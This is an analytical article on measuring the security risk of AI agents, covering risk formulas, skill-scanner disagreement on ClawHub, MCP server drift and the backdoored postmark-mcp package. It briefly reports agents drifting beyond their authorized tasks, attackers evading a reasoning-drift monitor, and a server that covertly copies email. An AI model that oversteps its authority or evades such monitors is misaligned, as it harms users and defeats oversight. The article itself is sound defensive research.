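The label agreement may be no better than chance. The paper doesn't give the split between Moderate and Elevated. If it was six and six, and the second scorer used each label as often as the first did, assigning the second scorer's labels at random would produce a match about 43 per cent of the time. The researchers accept that the labels need calibration, ideally with human security reviewers.

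Even perfect agreement would show only that the two formulas are consistent with each other, not that they are accurate. The same researchers designed both, and both use the same records. If a record omits a shell, neither score accounts for it. If the researchers overestimate the danger of long-term memory, both scores may be too high for agents that have it.

Scoring systems with separate designers can agree far less. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* grouped the results of CVSS, SSVC and an exploitation-prediction system into categories and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree only as often as expected by chance. The values for pairs of these systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.02, partly because the systems measure different things. The low values therefore don't show which system is wrong. Researchers have to check a score's accuracy against something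 outside its formula, such as later incidents, as they have done with the OpenSSF Scorecard.

### A formula that multiplies autonomy by impact

*Recursive Governance*, from July 2026, also scores what an agent may do, and it publishes its weights. It is about financial firms, which need to know how much harm each agent could cause. The score is

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T.

Impact (I) runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy (A) from 1 to 5. T is the total for the agent's tools. Each tool adds 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads outside data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible changes, such as executing a trade. T is capped at 20, so the maximum score is 38. Tier 1, the riskiest, starts at 28.5 and Tier 2 at 15.2.

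Multiplying autonomy by impact makes autonomy count for more when the agent can do more harm. One extra level of autonomy adds 6 points to the score of an agent with an impact of 10, but 1.2 points to that of an agent with an impact of 2. A plain average of autonomy and impact would add the same amount in both cases.

Adding many tools can be enough to raise an agent's tier, although the paper claims to prove that it never is. An agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 2 starts at 8.4 points, in Tier 3, and adding forty tools that only read internal data brings it to 16.4, in Tier 2. The paper bases its proof on the fact that tools contribute at most 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, less than the 15.2 needed for Tier 2, but this shows only that an agent can't reach Tier 2 on tool points alone.

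Tool points also affect the agents' tiers in the paper's simulated inventory. Without them, five of the six Tier 2 agents would drop to Tier 3, and two of the four Tier 1 agents would drop to Tier 2. This effect may be right for agents with dangerous tools, but it means the tool weights deserve as much scrutiny as the rest of the formula. AgentRiskBOM's input for tools can't rise with the number of tools, because it uses only the highest tier among them.

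### A list of changes beside a score

AgentRiskBOM calls a change in what an agent is able or permitted to do "agentic authority drift". This drift can happen while the agent's model and code stay the same, such as when a team adds a tool that can write data, gives a credential broader access or removes an approval step. Both a score and a list of changes can reveal the drift, and a reader can compare the two using the published weights of *Recursive Governance*.

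An example agent has an impact of 10 and one tool, which executes trades. A person reviews its logs every day, which is autonomy level 3. Its score is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20.0. The table shows three possible next versions.

| List of changes | Score |
|---|---|
| Daily log review replaced by review of exceptions only (autonomy 3 to 4) | 26.0 |
| Tools added for wire transfers, credit decisions and account closures | 26.0 |
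| The same three tools added, and a person can now stop each action before a timeout (autonomy 3 to 2) | 20.0 |

The first two versions get the same 6 points, but their changes call for different responses. The team could restore the daily review in the first version, while for the second it should ask whether a trading agent needs to close accounts.

The score doesn't change in the third version, so a manager following the trend has no reason to ask questions. Yet the agent has three new ways to do irreversible damage, and the firm depends on someone being awake during the timeout. The extra supervision may well be enough, but a person should decide that after seeing both changes. The three new tools also bring T to its limit of 20, so a fifth irreversible tool would appear in the list without raising the score.

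The score is still useful here because it shows that the first two versions have moved most of the way to Tier 1. It can also help a reviewer with forty changed agents decide where to start. The list helps the reviewer decide what to do next, because each kind of change suggests a control. For example, AgentRiskBOM's program matches outside communication with approval before sending and a list of permitted domains.

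### The test with 33 injected changes

AgentRiskBOM tested its comparison program by altering the records of the 13 agents. For each agent, the test randomly selected up to three changes, such as a new tool, a wider permission, more autonomy, longer memory, disabled logging or a missing approval gate. Of the selected changes, 33 were applicable to their agents. The program found all 33 and correctly identified the type of each.

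This result is expected because every change was to a field that the program compares. The test does show that the format can express these changes and that a team could check for them automatically before each release. AgentGate, described earlier, does this for an agent's tools, while AgentRiskBOM also covers approvals, memory and logs. The researchers say that the test did not measure the discovery of vulnerabilities in general. They report no trial with harmless edits, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

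The comparison can't detect a change that isn't in the record. For example, if a team writes its record from the shared project files, the comparison will miss a shell approval saved in a developer's private settings. It would also miss new behaviour in a connected server if the configuration that points to the server stayed the same.

The design in *Recursive Governance* reduces the first problem by reading configuration files automatically after every change and at regular intervals. It also compares the hash of the prompt in use with the registered hash and suspends the agent if they differ. For Tier 1 agents, it makes this comparison at every call. These checks catch changes that a developer forgot to declare, but only in the files and prompts they cover.

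AgentRiskBOM reports that its record makes 100 per cent of the applicable risk categories visible, against 10.5 per cent for an ordinary software bill of materials. This result has the same limitation as the 33 changes. The researchers chose the 14 categories themselves, along with the fields a reviewer needs to notice each one, so the high figure shows that the format fits their list of risks, but not whether the list is complete.

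### When behaviour changes and the record doesn't

An agent can also go beyond its task while its declared permissions stay the same. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this by the similar term "authorization drift". Each step looks reasonable, but together the steps take the agent past its limits. It might start with the dataset it has permission to use and move on to a related one, or schedule follow-up work that nobody requested. Comparing the records from before and after would show no difference.

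*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) suggests comparing actions with recorded approvals instead. Its detector records a baseline of the kinds of tool and action an agent uses early in a delegated task. If the agent later takes a new kind of high-impact action, such as sharing a file outside the company, the detector checks for an approval that widened the agent's authority and flags the action if there is none. If an agent overreaches from the start, the overreach would become part of the baseline, so the detector would not treat it as new.

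The method also needs good logs, which many agents lack. AgentRiskBOM separately scores, out of 100, whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident, based partly on logging. Coding agents averaged 34.6 and document-search agents 21.0.

*Recursive Governance* monitors an agent's stated reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts. A second model turns each piece of reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average vector from approved test runs serves as the baseline (**g**), and the monitor compares it with the average from the latest production runs (**p**):

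D = 1 − cosine similarity of **g** and **p**.

D is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. If D passes a threshold, a person reviews a sample of the agent's reasoning. If D exceeds one and a half times the threshold, or the review takes too long, the system takes the agent offline.

The threshold has to allow for random variation. For a Tier 1 agent, the baseline comes from 500 runs and the production average from only 100, so the production average varies more. The researchers first considered a common method that splits the 500 runs into halves and measures the difference between them. In their simulation, this method flagged about 90 per cent of the Tier 1 agents that had not changed. Drawing samples of 500 and 100 instead solved the problem.

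With the corrected threshold, the monitor flagged all seven simulated agents whose reasoning the researchers had altered and none of the ten they had left unaltered. This evidence is limited because the simulation used synthetic vectors and no language model. The researchers also made the alterations large, so the flagged agents had values of D between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold. The simulation shows that the arithmetic can detect a large shift, but not how it would perform on small shifts in real text.

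The researchers also acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. An attacker who knew the baseline could try to change what the agent does while keeping D below the threshold. D, like a risk score, gives only the size of a change, so the reviewer has to read the reasoning to find out whether an agent has started approving loans for bad reasons or has just met an unusual customer.

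## ClawHub: scanners that disagree about the same skill

The comparisons so far changed the formula but kept the example agent's six findings fixed. But the findings depend on the scanner, and no formula can correct for a problem the scanner missed or wrongly reported. ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw, runs several scanners on the same skills, so its results show how much the choice of scanner matters.

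### Three scanners and an automated verdict

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, published scan results for 67,453 skills, using the latest public version of each on 31 May 2026. The results come from three kinds of scanner:

- VirusTotal runs a skill's files through about seventy antivirus engines and checks the reputation of web addresses. It mainly recognises known malware.
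- Static analysis searches the skill's text and code for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords or commands that delete files.
- SkillSpector, the NVIDIA scanner that adds up points per finding, uses rules and a language model to assess what a skill tells an agent to do and how much authority that requires.

Another program, ClawScan, combines these results with information about each skill's origin and moderation to produce the registry's verdict. It rated 61.9 per cent of the skills clean, 37.8 per cent suspicious and 0.3 per cent (206 skills) malicious. "Suspicious" means somebody should review the skill before trusting it.

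A language model, GPT-5.5, produced 99.6 per cent of ClawScan's verdicts, and the dataset contains no human labels to check them against. ClawScan also receives the scanners' results before it gives a verdict, so it isn't an independent test of which scanner is right. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, acknowledge this and study how often the scanners agree, not how often they are correct.

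### How little the flags overlap

SkillSpector flagged 48.7 per cent of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7 per cent and static analysis 6.6 per cent. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, just over half the registry, but all three flagged only 468, or 0.69 per cent. Of the flagged skills, 81.9 per cent had a flag from one scanner only.

The table shows the overlap for each pair of scanners. The third column gives the skills that both flagged as a share of those that either flagged. The fourth gives the highest share possible given how many skills each scanner flagged, which the pair would reach if the scanner with more flags had flagged every skill the other did.

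| Pair | Both flagged | Actual share | Highest possible share | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 6.5% | 84.9% | 0.054 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% | 15.9% | 0.045 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% | 13.5% | 0.082 |

No pair of scanners shares more than 10.4 per cent of its combined flags, but for the two pairs with SkillSpector this is partly because SkillSpector flagged so many skills. It flagged 79 per cent of the skills that static analysis flagged, and about 29,000 others. Of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged, SkillSpector flagged 26,527. The disagreement between VirusTotal and static analysis is much clearer, because they flagged similar numbers of skills but few of the same ones.

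The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

VirusTotal and static analysis gave the same answer, flag or no flag, for 87.4 per cent of the skills. That sounds high, but both leave most skills unflagged. If each had spread its flags at random, they would still have agreed on 86.7 per cent. Kappa is therefore

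(0.8742 − 0.8670) / (1 − 0.8670) = 0.054,

which is barely better than chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Unequal flag rates limit kappa too. For static analysis and SkillSpector it could not have exceeded about 0.14, so 0.082 is less bad than it looks.

### SkillSpector and VirusTotal on malicious skills

The scanners' results also depend on the kind of skill. This table shows, for each ClawScan verdict, the share of skills that each scanner flagged.

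| ClawScan verdict | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (41,743) | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious (25,504) | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious (206) | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. It flagged clean skills almost five times as often as malicious ones. VirusTotal flagged most of the malicious skills but few of the suspicious ones.

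Koc and colleagues attribute this to differences in what each scanner inspects. Antivirus engines scan the code files that come with a skill, which is where malware usually is. In ClawHub's pipeline, SkillSpector mainly assesses the instructions and declared capabilities. Its flags often mean that a skill could do a lot of damage, not that anyone intends it to. For example, a skill called `scald/granola` copies meeting notes to local files using the user's logged-in session. SkillSpector gave it 100, the worst possible score, while ClawScan rated it clean. Both results are reasonable, because the skill does what it claims, but a user should still know what access it has.

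The explanation is plausible, but the figures for malicious skills are weak evidence for it. ClawScan labeled only 206 skills malicious, and it based those labels partly on VirusTotal's results.

A score that counted flags would do badly on these 206 skills. The three scanners raised 190 flags across 156 of them, so at most 34 skills have flags from more than one scanner. A rule that required two scanners to agree would miss at least 172 skills.

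### Any scanner, most scanners or all of them

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh. Three were the marketplace's own, and the researchers added Cisco's Skill Scanner and an analysis by GPT-5.3. Of these skills, 6,032 were flagged by exactly one scanner, 1,629 by two, 540 by three, 168 by four and 33 by all five. The next table adds up these counts and applies the same rules to ClawHub's three scanners.

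| Rule for calling a skill bad | Skills.sh, five scanners | ClawHub, three scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Any scanner flags it | 31.0% | 52.8% |
| Two or more | 8.7% | 9.6% |
| Three or more | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| All five | 0.1% | – |

The share of skills on Skills.sh counted as bad is therefore nearly a third under the "any" rule or about one in 800 under the "all" rule. Neither figure is an estimate of how many skills are malicious. The "any" total depends heavily on the scanner that flags the most skills, and adding another scanner can only raise it. The "all" total can't exceed the number flagged by the scanner that flags the fewest, and adding another can only lower it. Under either rule, figures from before and after the registry added a scanner would therefore not be comparable.

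Applying the "any" rule a second time, to repositories, raises the flagged share further. Holzbauer and colleagues found that at least one scanner flagged 19.3 per cent of a larger set of Skills.sh skills. When they counted a repository as bad if it contained any flagged skill, the share rose to 45.9 per cent of all repositories and 61.4 per cent of those with widely installed skills. A repository with many skills has more chances to contain a false alarm, just as a large agent setup has more places to lose points.

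The rule also determines how much work reviewers have. Spending five minutes on each ClawHub skill with at least one flag would take almost 3,000 hours. Requiring two flags would cut that to about 540 hours, but reviewers would not see most of the skills that ClawScan classified as malicious.

### How often the scanners are right

Agreement between scanners doesn't show whether they are right. To check that, someone has to decide independently of the scanners which skills are bad. Three measures are then useful. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of bad skills that a scanner flags. The false-positive rate is the share of good skills that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

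*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the results of the ClawHub registry's three scanners. In June 2026, all three had a usable result for 61,990 listings, and they disagreed on 23,702 of them, or 38 per cent. Two reviewers with experience in software security then judged whether each of 180 skills raised a definite concern that a person should review, which is a broader question than whether the skill is malicious. They did not see the scanners' results, and they settled their differences by discussion.

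| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61.1% | 18.7% | 67.4% |
| Static analysis | 21.7% | 4.6% | 74.8% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% | 50.7% |

Even the most sensitive scanner missed almost four in ten of the skills that needed review. The reviewers found a concern in 24.2 per cent of the skills that no scanner flagged. A clean result from all three scanners is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe.

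These rates apply to a small and unusual group of 180 skills, which Xiong and Zhang drew from 276 whose current files exactly matched an archive from March. The group could not include any malicious skill that the registry had removed by June, which may make VirusTotal look less useful than it is.

Other researchers have tested scanners on collections of known malicious and benign skills. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, combined 13 public sources into a benchmark of 9,740 skills. They did not use ClawHub's verdicts as correct labels because those verdicts are automated. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, used 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, and ran the scanners that need a language model with three different models. *The Devil Wears Markdown* tested Cisco's scanner on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills.

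| Scanner and setup | Test | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, no language model | Wang, Liu and colleagues | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Cisco, no language model | Yang and colleagues | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco, no language model | *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco, with language model | Yang and colleagues | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillSpector, no language model | Wang, Liu and colleagues | 0% | 0.6% |
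| SkillSpector, no language model | Yang and colleagues | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector, with language model | Yang and colleagues | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| SkillFortify | Wang, Liu and colleagues | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| ClawHub's own rules | Yang and colleagues | 7.4% | 0% |

SkillFortify flagged benign skills about twice as often as malicious ones. Without a language model, Cisco's scanner found between 2.5 and 91 per cent of the malicious skills across tests. Several differences between the tests account for at least some of this range. Wang, Liu and colleagues gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction text, without its scripts, and counted only Cisco's high and critical findings. The results apply to those setups and aren't general ratings of the products.

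The choice of test skills can matter just as much. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that VirusTotal's recall differed by 66 percentage points between malicious skills found in the wild and their full benchmark. It was among the best tools on the wild skills but near the bottom on the full set. Two accounts had published 81 per cent of the wild skills, so a tool that recognised their pattern would score well on that set.

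A scanner's precision can also look much better in a benchmark than it would in a registry. The best performer in Yang and colleagues' test, a community tool called skill-vetter, found 93.0 per cent of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3 per cent of the benign ones. Its precision was 95.7 per cent, but 60 per cent of the test skills were malicious. In a registry of 10,000 skills of which 100 were malicious, the same rates would give 93 correct flags and about 624 false alarms, so only 13 per cent of the flags would be right.

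### Does disagreement mean that the scanners complement each other?

Defenders of using several scanners can reply that scanners should be expected to disagree when they look for different risks, just as a smoke detector and a burglar alarm rarely go off together even when both work. Koc and colleagues take this view and recommend combining scanners in layers, with each covering a different type of risk.

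The reply fits VirusTotal and SkillSpector fairly well, since antivirus engines can't judge whether a skill has too much authority. But it doesn't explain why one scanner gives different answers when only its language model changes. In Yang and colleagues' test, SkillSpector flagged 7.0 per cent of benign skills with Qwen3.6 and 22.2 per cent with GPT-5.4, so some of the disagreement is error. Xiong and Zhang point out that low overlap alone can't show that scanners complement each other, because two unreliable scanners would also flag different skills.

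A better test is whether the extra scanners find bad skills that the first one missed. A rough calculation from the rates that Xiong and Zhang published suggests that about 107 of the 276 skills needed review. The language-model scanner flagged about 97 skills, of which about 65 needed review. At least one of the three scanners flagged 122, of which about 70 needed review. Adding static analysis and VirusTotal under an "any" rule therefore found about five more skills that needed review and raised about twenty more false alarms. Of the 25 skills that only those two scanners flagged, about one in five needed review, which is no better than the 24 per cent among skills with no flag.

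Twenty-five skills are too few to be conclusive, and the result might differ for malware. On ClawHub as a whole, dropping VirusTotal would remove the only scanner that flagged most of the skills ClawScan labeled malicious. A second scanner can therefore help with one kind of problem while adding mostly noise for another.

Two scanners can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a skill is malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues used a language model to check 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 had flagged, looking at whether the rest of the skill's repository explained its behaviour. Only 15 cases, or 0.52 per cent, remained suspicious. Two people reviewed 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign. The check used only extracts from each repository, and a malicious skill in a respectable project could pass it, so the true share may be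 higher. Yang and colleagues found that the most common cause of false alarms, across the scanners they tested, was access to passwords or local data that the skill needed for its job. One skill that makes phone calls was flagged for sending its access key to the service that had issued it.

The way a tool combines its evidence also affects the result. Cisco's scanner adds the language model's findings to those from its rules and never removes any, so adding the model could only raise the false-positive rate, which went from 12.0 per cent to at least 16.6. SkillSpector has a language model review all the findings and discard those it can't confirm. With Qwen3.6, this lowered false positives from 17.3 to 7.0 per cent and raised recall from 52.0 to 68.7. With GPT-5.4, recall rose much more, but false positives also rose. Having one method check another's findings can work better than pooling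 them, depending on the model that does the checking.

### What a combined score should keep visible

The most important detail to keep is which scanner raised each flag. Of the skills that VirusTotal flagged, ClawScan called 2.9 per cent malicious, compared with 0.04 per cent of those that SkillSpector flagged. A score that counts flags gives the same weight to a flag from either scanner. Separate results for malware and for authority would let a reader distinguish suspected malware, which calls for removing the skill, from broad access to email, which may be acceptable once the user knows about it.

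The underlying findings need to stay visible even when the total score is low. Yang and colleagues examined 454 cases in which SkillSpector, run with a language model, failed to block a malicious skill. In 203 of them, SkillSpector reported the malicious behaviour but rated it too mildly for the total to reach the threshold, so someone who read the findings could have caught it.

Missing scan results need their own label. In the May dataset, 1,580 skills had no VirusTotal result and another 233 had an outdated one. Koc and colleagues counted these as not flagged, which is reasonable for measuring overlap, but displaying them as clean in a registry would imply that they had been checked. Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries show unknown results as unknown, along with each scanner's version and what it inspected. The record should also name the language model each scanner uses, because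 the choice of model can triple the false-positive rate.

A registry can then choose a different rule for each decision. It might hold a skill for human review if any scanner flags it as malware, because requiring a second scanner to agree would miss most of the skills that ClawScan called malicious. For flags about authority, it could show a notice to the user and send only the most serious cases to a reviewer. Before blocking skills automatically, it should measure the rule's precision on a random sample of its own skills, including some that no scanner flagged.

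## A scan of 3,171 repositories: when the score moves and the setup does not

ClawHub's three scanners produced different results for the same skills. A single scanner can also produce different results for the same files if its makers change the rules between scans. Kapner and colleagues at Red Hat published several totals for the same repositories and explained each difference, which makes it possible to measure this effect.

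### What the team counted

The researchers began with 9,295 public GitHub repositories, most of which advertise or distribute agent tools. They removed duplicates, failed downloads and repositories with too few agent components, which left 3,171. Of these, 2,660 are setups that combine at least two kinds of component. The other 511 are collections of five or more skills with almost nothing else. The main results cover six categories of finding.

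| Category | Setups | Collections |
|---|---|---|
| MCP package without a fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | 0 |
| Broad permission to execute commands | 67 (2.5%) | 0 |
| Skill that preapproves broad tool use | 101 (3.8%) | 19 (3.7%) |
| Sub-agent without a description | 22 (0.8%) | 0 |
| Skill without its header fields | 60 (2.3%) | 18 (3.5%) |
| Skill header without a description | 4 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Any of the six | 475 (17.9%) | 35 (6.8%) |

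The first three categories are security exposures, and 409 setups (15.4 per cent) have at least one of them. The other three are format errors that may stop a component from loading or from working in another client.

Even these simple percentages depend on the denominator. Unpinned packages occur in 9.8 per cent of all setups, but in 24.5 per cent of those with MCP configuration. A dashboard that switched from the first figure to the second would show the rate more than doubling, even though no setup had changed. Collections show zeros because a repository with MCP configuration doesn't count as a collection, so the zeros are not evidence of safety.

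### Four totals for the same setups

The 17.9 per cent is the last of four totals.

| Stage | Setups flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 31 candidate rules | 678 | 25.5% |
| Only the six selected rules | 503 | 18.9% |
| After correcting one permission rule | 488 | 18.3% |
| After review in context | 475 | 17.9% |

The number of flagged setups fell by 30 per cent between the first row and the last, although no repository changed. Of the 203 setups that dropped out, choosing the six rules removed 175, the correction 15 and the review 13. These numbers would differ somewhat if the steps came in another order, because many setups have several findings.

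To count towards the headline total, a rule needed at least 50 findings that a second program could check, 97 per cent agreement between the two programs, and a review that kept at least 80 per cent of the flagged cases. These criteria favour reliable rules, but the first excludes rare problems, however serious. A rule with 20 findings would not count, even if all were confirmed. The researchers also chose the rules using the same repositories they reported on, so meeting the criteria doesn't predict how a rule would perform elsewhere.

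Adding a rule can raise the total just as much. A rule outside the 31, which checks for references to files that don't exist, flagged 33.1 per cent of setups by itself. Including it would have raised the first total from 25.5 per cent to at least 33.1 per cent. In a sample of 112 of its alerts, 42 were about files that the agent was supposed to create later.

### Why two programs made the same mistake

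The corrected rule concerned `find`, a command that searches for files. Its `-exec` option runs another command on every file found, so the scanner treated a permission such as `Bash(find *)` as permission to run anything.

According to Anthropic, a rule like `Bash(find *)` can't automatically approve a `find` command that runs other commands, deletes files or writes them. In the standard manual mode, Claude Code still asks the user before running one. Ordinary `find` searches usually run without a prompt even without the rule, because they are on Claude Code's built-in list of read-only commands. The rule therefore grants far less than it appears to.

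To guard against scanner errors, the researchers used a separate script to download the flagged repositories again and check the findings. Across the whole audit, it confirmed 8,435 of the 8,547 findings that it could confirm or reject, or 98.7 per cent. It also confirmed the `find` entries, because they were in the files. The same team had written both programs from the same definitions, so the script could not catch a mistake in the definition itself.

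Correcting the rule removed 62 findings. The error would have surfaced earlier if someone had tested the client itself by putting the permission in a settings file, having the agent try `find -exec`, and seeing whether a prompt appeared. Kapner and colleagues recommend keeping such tests for each client version, including tests of the documented exceptions.

### How often a person agreed

Finally, the team reviewed each combination of repository and rule. If the second program confirmed the findings and nothing about the case depended on context, the pipeline accepted it. Otherwise, the team used a language model to classify the case as a defect or not. One of the researchers then judged the cases by hand.

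| Cases | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All 743 | 93.3% | 0.76 |
| The 157 that went to the language model | 70.7% | 0.23 |

On the difficult cases, the model and the person agreed 70.7 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.23. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 62 per cent agreement, so the two agreed only slightly more often than that. The high overall figure comes from the 586 easy cases, where the two percentages together imply about four disagreements.

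Those easy cases probably included most of the mistaken `find` permissions, since both programs had accepted them. If so, the human reviewer accepted nearly all of them too. The reviewer was also an author who knew the scanner well, which makes a shared misunderstanding more likely.

The disputed cases hardly affect the overall total, which is 17.8 per cent of setups if all of them are rejected and 18.3 per cent if all are accepted. But for a team whose own setup is disputed, a release can depend on the verdict, and the verdict depends heavily on who judges the case.

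### Series breaks

The new OWASP formula caused a series break, which is a jump in scores that comes only from a change in how they are measured. RiskRubric's new weights could cause another. Changes to detection rules are easier to miss, because scanner makers update rules routinely and seldom announce the effect on scores.

The version number on a scan report may not show that the scanner has changed. All the scan records in the Red Hat study list scanner version 7.15.0, but 2,861 of them come from one state of the scanner's code and 310 from another. The researchers could tell them apart only because each record also stores a commit identifier, which specifies the exact saved state of the code.

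The example agent from the earlier sections shows how a break can mislead. In June it has its original six findings and scores 72 with MCP Scanner's penalties. In July the team replaces the unrestricted shell with a short list of permitted commands that includes `Bash(find *)`. The first version of the team's scanner wrongly reports that permission as a high finding, as harness-eval did. In August the scanner's maker corrects the rule, and a developer adds a second unpinned MCP package, a medium finding.

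| Month | Change to the agent | Score at the time | Rescored with the new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | None | 72 | 72 |
| July | Shell access narrowed | 72 | 87 |
| August | Unpinned package added | 82 | 82 |

An important repair made the agent safer in July, and it became slightly riskier in August. The original chart shows no improvement in July and a 10-point improvement in August. The rescored line shows both changes in the correct month and direction.

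The team could also run both scanner versions on the August files. The old version gives 67 and the new one 82, so the update raises the score by 15 points and the developer's change lowered it by 5. But the team can't correct the old chart by adding 15 points to every earlier score. The June score needs no adjustment, because the agent had no `find` rule then. The size of the adjustment depends on each agent's files, so a company with a hundred agents has to rescore each of them.

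### How to rescore old snapshots

Kapner and colleagues corrected their own results in a way that a security team could copy. Their script first checks that it has the right archived data and reproduces the original totals. It then applies the correction and outputs the new totals and a list of every excluded finding, so readers can check the new figure.

They worked from stored findings, which is enough when a correction removes a rule or changes its weight. Adding a rule requires the original files, because the first scan didn't check for that problem. The team therefore has to keep a copy of the configuration for each point on the chart, as well as the raw findings, the scanner's commit and the weights. But if the July snapshot contains only the name of an unpinned package, no later scan can establish which version was running in July.

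A chart should mark the date of every rule change, even after rescoring, because people may have made decisions based on the old scores. Updating the scanner and the agent at different times, with at least one scan in between, also helps separate their effects on the score.

Some scanners offer a partial substitute. *Agent Audit* can compare a scan with a stored baseline, so a team can adopt the tool without facing every old problem at once. Such comparisons can also have series breaks. If the baseline is a list of earlier findings, a year-old problem will appear as new when a new rule first detects it.

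### Servers that change behind the same name

Rescoring can't help when the risk changes but the files stay the same. An agent's configuration usually contains only the name or address of an MCP server. The server's code is elsewhere, and its owner can change it without changing the configuration.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the complete public MCP registry as of August 2026, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1 per cent had changed their description, packages or network address. In 40.6 per cent, at least one change was silent: the description or destination changed but the identifiers did not. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, which may simply be better worded. The 370 servers (4.2 per cent) that kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host are more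 worrying. Kraishan believes that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that both may come from careless development. If so, frequent silent changes would be a warning sign that is easy to check, but not a cause of the weaknesses.

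The 51.1 per cent figure overstates how fast most servers drift, because it leaves out the majority that had published only one version. About 21 per cent of all servers in the registry had changed. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed 19,099 servers in the same registry for 89 days and found that 11.9 per cent changed some part of their entry within 30 days, and only 3.3 per cent changed their description. Among servers with enough observations, three quarters never changed, while the most active 5 per cent made 61 per cent of the changes.

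Bharti also tested whether auditors could concentrate on the servers that had changed most in the past. Rechecking the top 5 per cent would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, because so few had changed before. Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description, rechecking the server whenever the hash changes, and regularly scanning the whole registry for new servers.

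Both studies cover only what the registry records, which doesn't include the tools a server offers. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which compared tools across releases, found that 32.5 per cent of the original tools had changed by the latest versions and another 22.1 per cent were gone. An agent's configuration file and its score can both stay the same through these changes.

### The postmark-mcp package

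Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a server that becomes harmful after users have come to trust it. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, includes a variant in which the code gains a backdoor while the tool's interface stays the same. This happened in September 2025 to the `postmark-mcp` package on npm, the public registry from which `npx` downloads JavaScript programs.

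The package let agents send email through Postmark, an email service. Postmark had no part in it and describes it as an impersonation. The early versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 began blind-copying every email to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also dates the malicious behaviour to that version. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and found one notable difference, the line that adds the outside address.

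The fifteen versions that are supposed to have built trust in the package came out within about two days, according to Snyk, which dates the first version to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. Yet Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, presents the package as a tool that developers had come to rely on every day. The number of victims is uncertain, partly because a download doesn't show that anyone used the package. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and calls its figure of 300 affected organisations a guess, while ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of 1,643 downloads.

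Suppose the example agent's unpinned package was `postmark-mcp`. On 16 September the agent scores 72, after losing 5 points for the missing version number, among other deductions. Its score is still 72 two days later, even though a new installation of the package now also sends every email to a stranger.

The agent's other medium finding is that it can send email without approval. Requiring approval would probably not have helped, because the server added the blind copy after the agent had supplied the recipient, subject and text. A person reviewing the call would have seen an ordinary email. Recording the version that the server reports would not have helped either, because in the code that Snyk published, version 1.0.18 still gives clients the version number 1.0.0.

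### What pinning fixes

A configuration that specified `postmark-mcp@1.0.15` would have kept the harmless version. Pinning determines which release a new installation gets, so a later version change has to appear in the configuration, where a reviewer or scanner can notice it. Pinning would be a real improvement for the quarter of MCP setups that have an unpinned package, and it takes very little work.

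But a pin can also keep a bad version in place. If the team had pinned version 1.0.16 on the day it came out, the scanner would have removed the 5-point deduction and raised the score to 77, even though the agent was leaking all its email. Deleting the package from npm didn't stop the copies people had already installed. How much a pin protects the team depends on how well someone reviewed the pinned version, and the pin also delays security fixes until someone changes it.

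Most packages also depend on other packages, which can still change if only the server is pinned. Kapner and colleagues note that controlling them takes a lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency. If a server runs on its owner's machines, a version number in the user's configuration does not control the code. Kraishan recommends that clients remember the host they first connected to and warn the user if it changes. This would reveal a move to another host but not new code on the old one.

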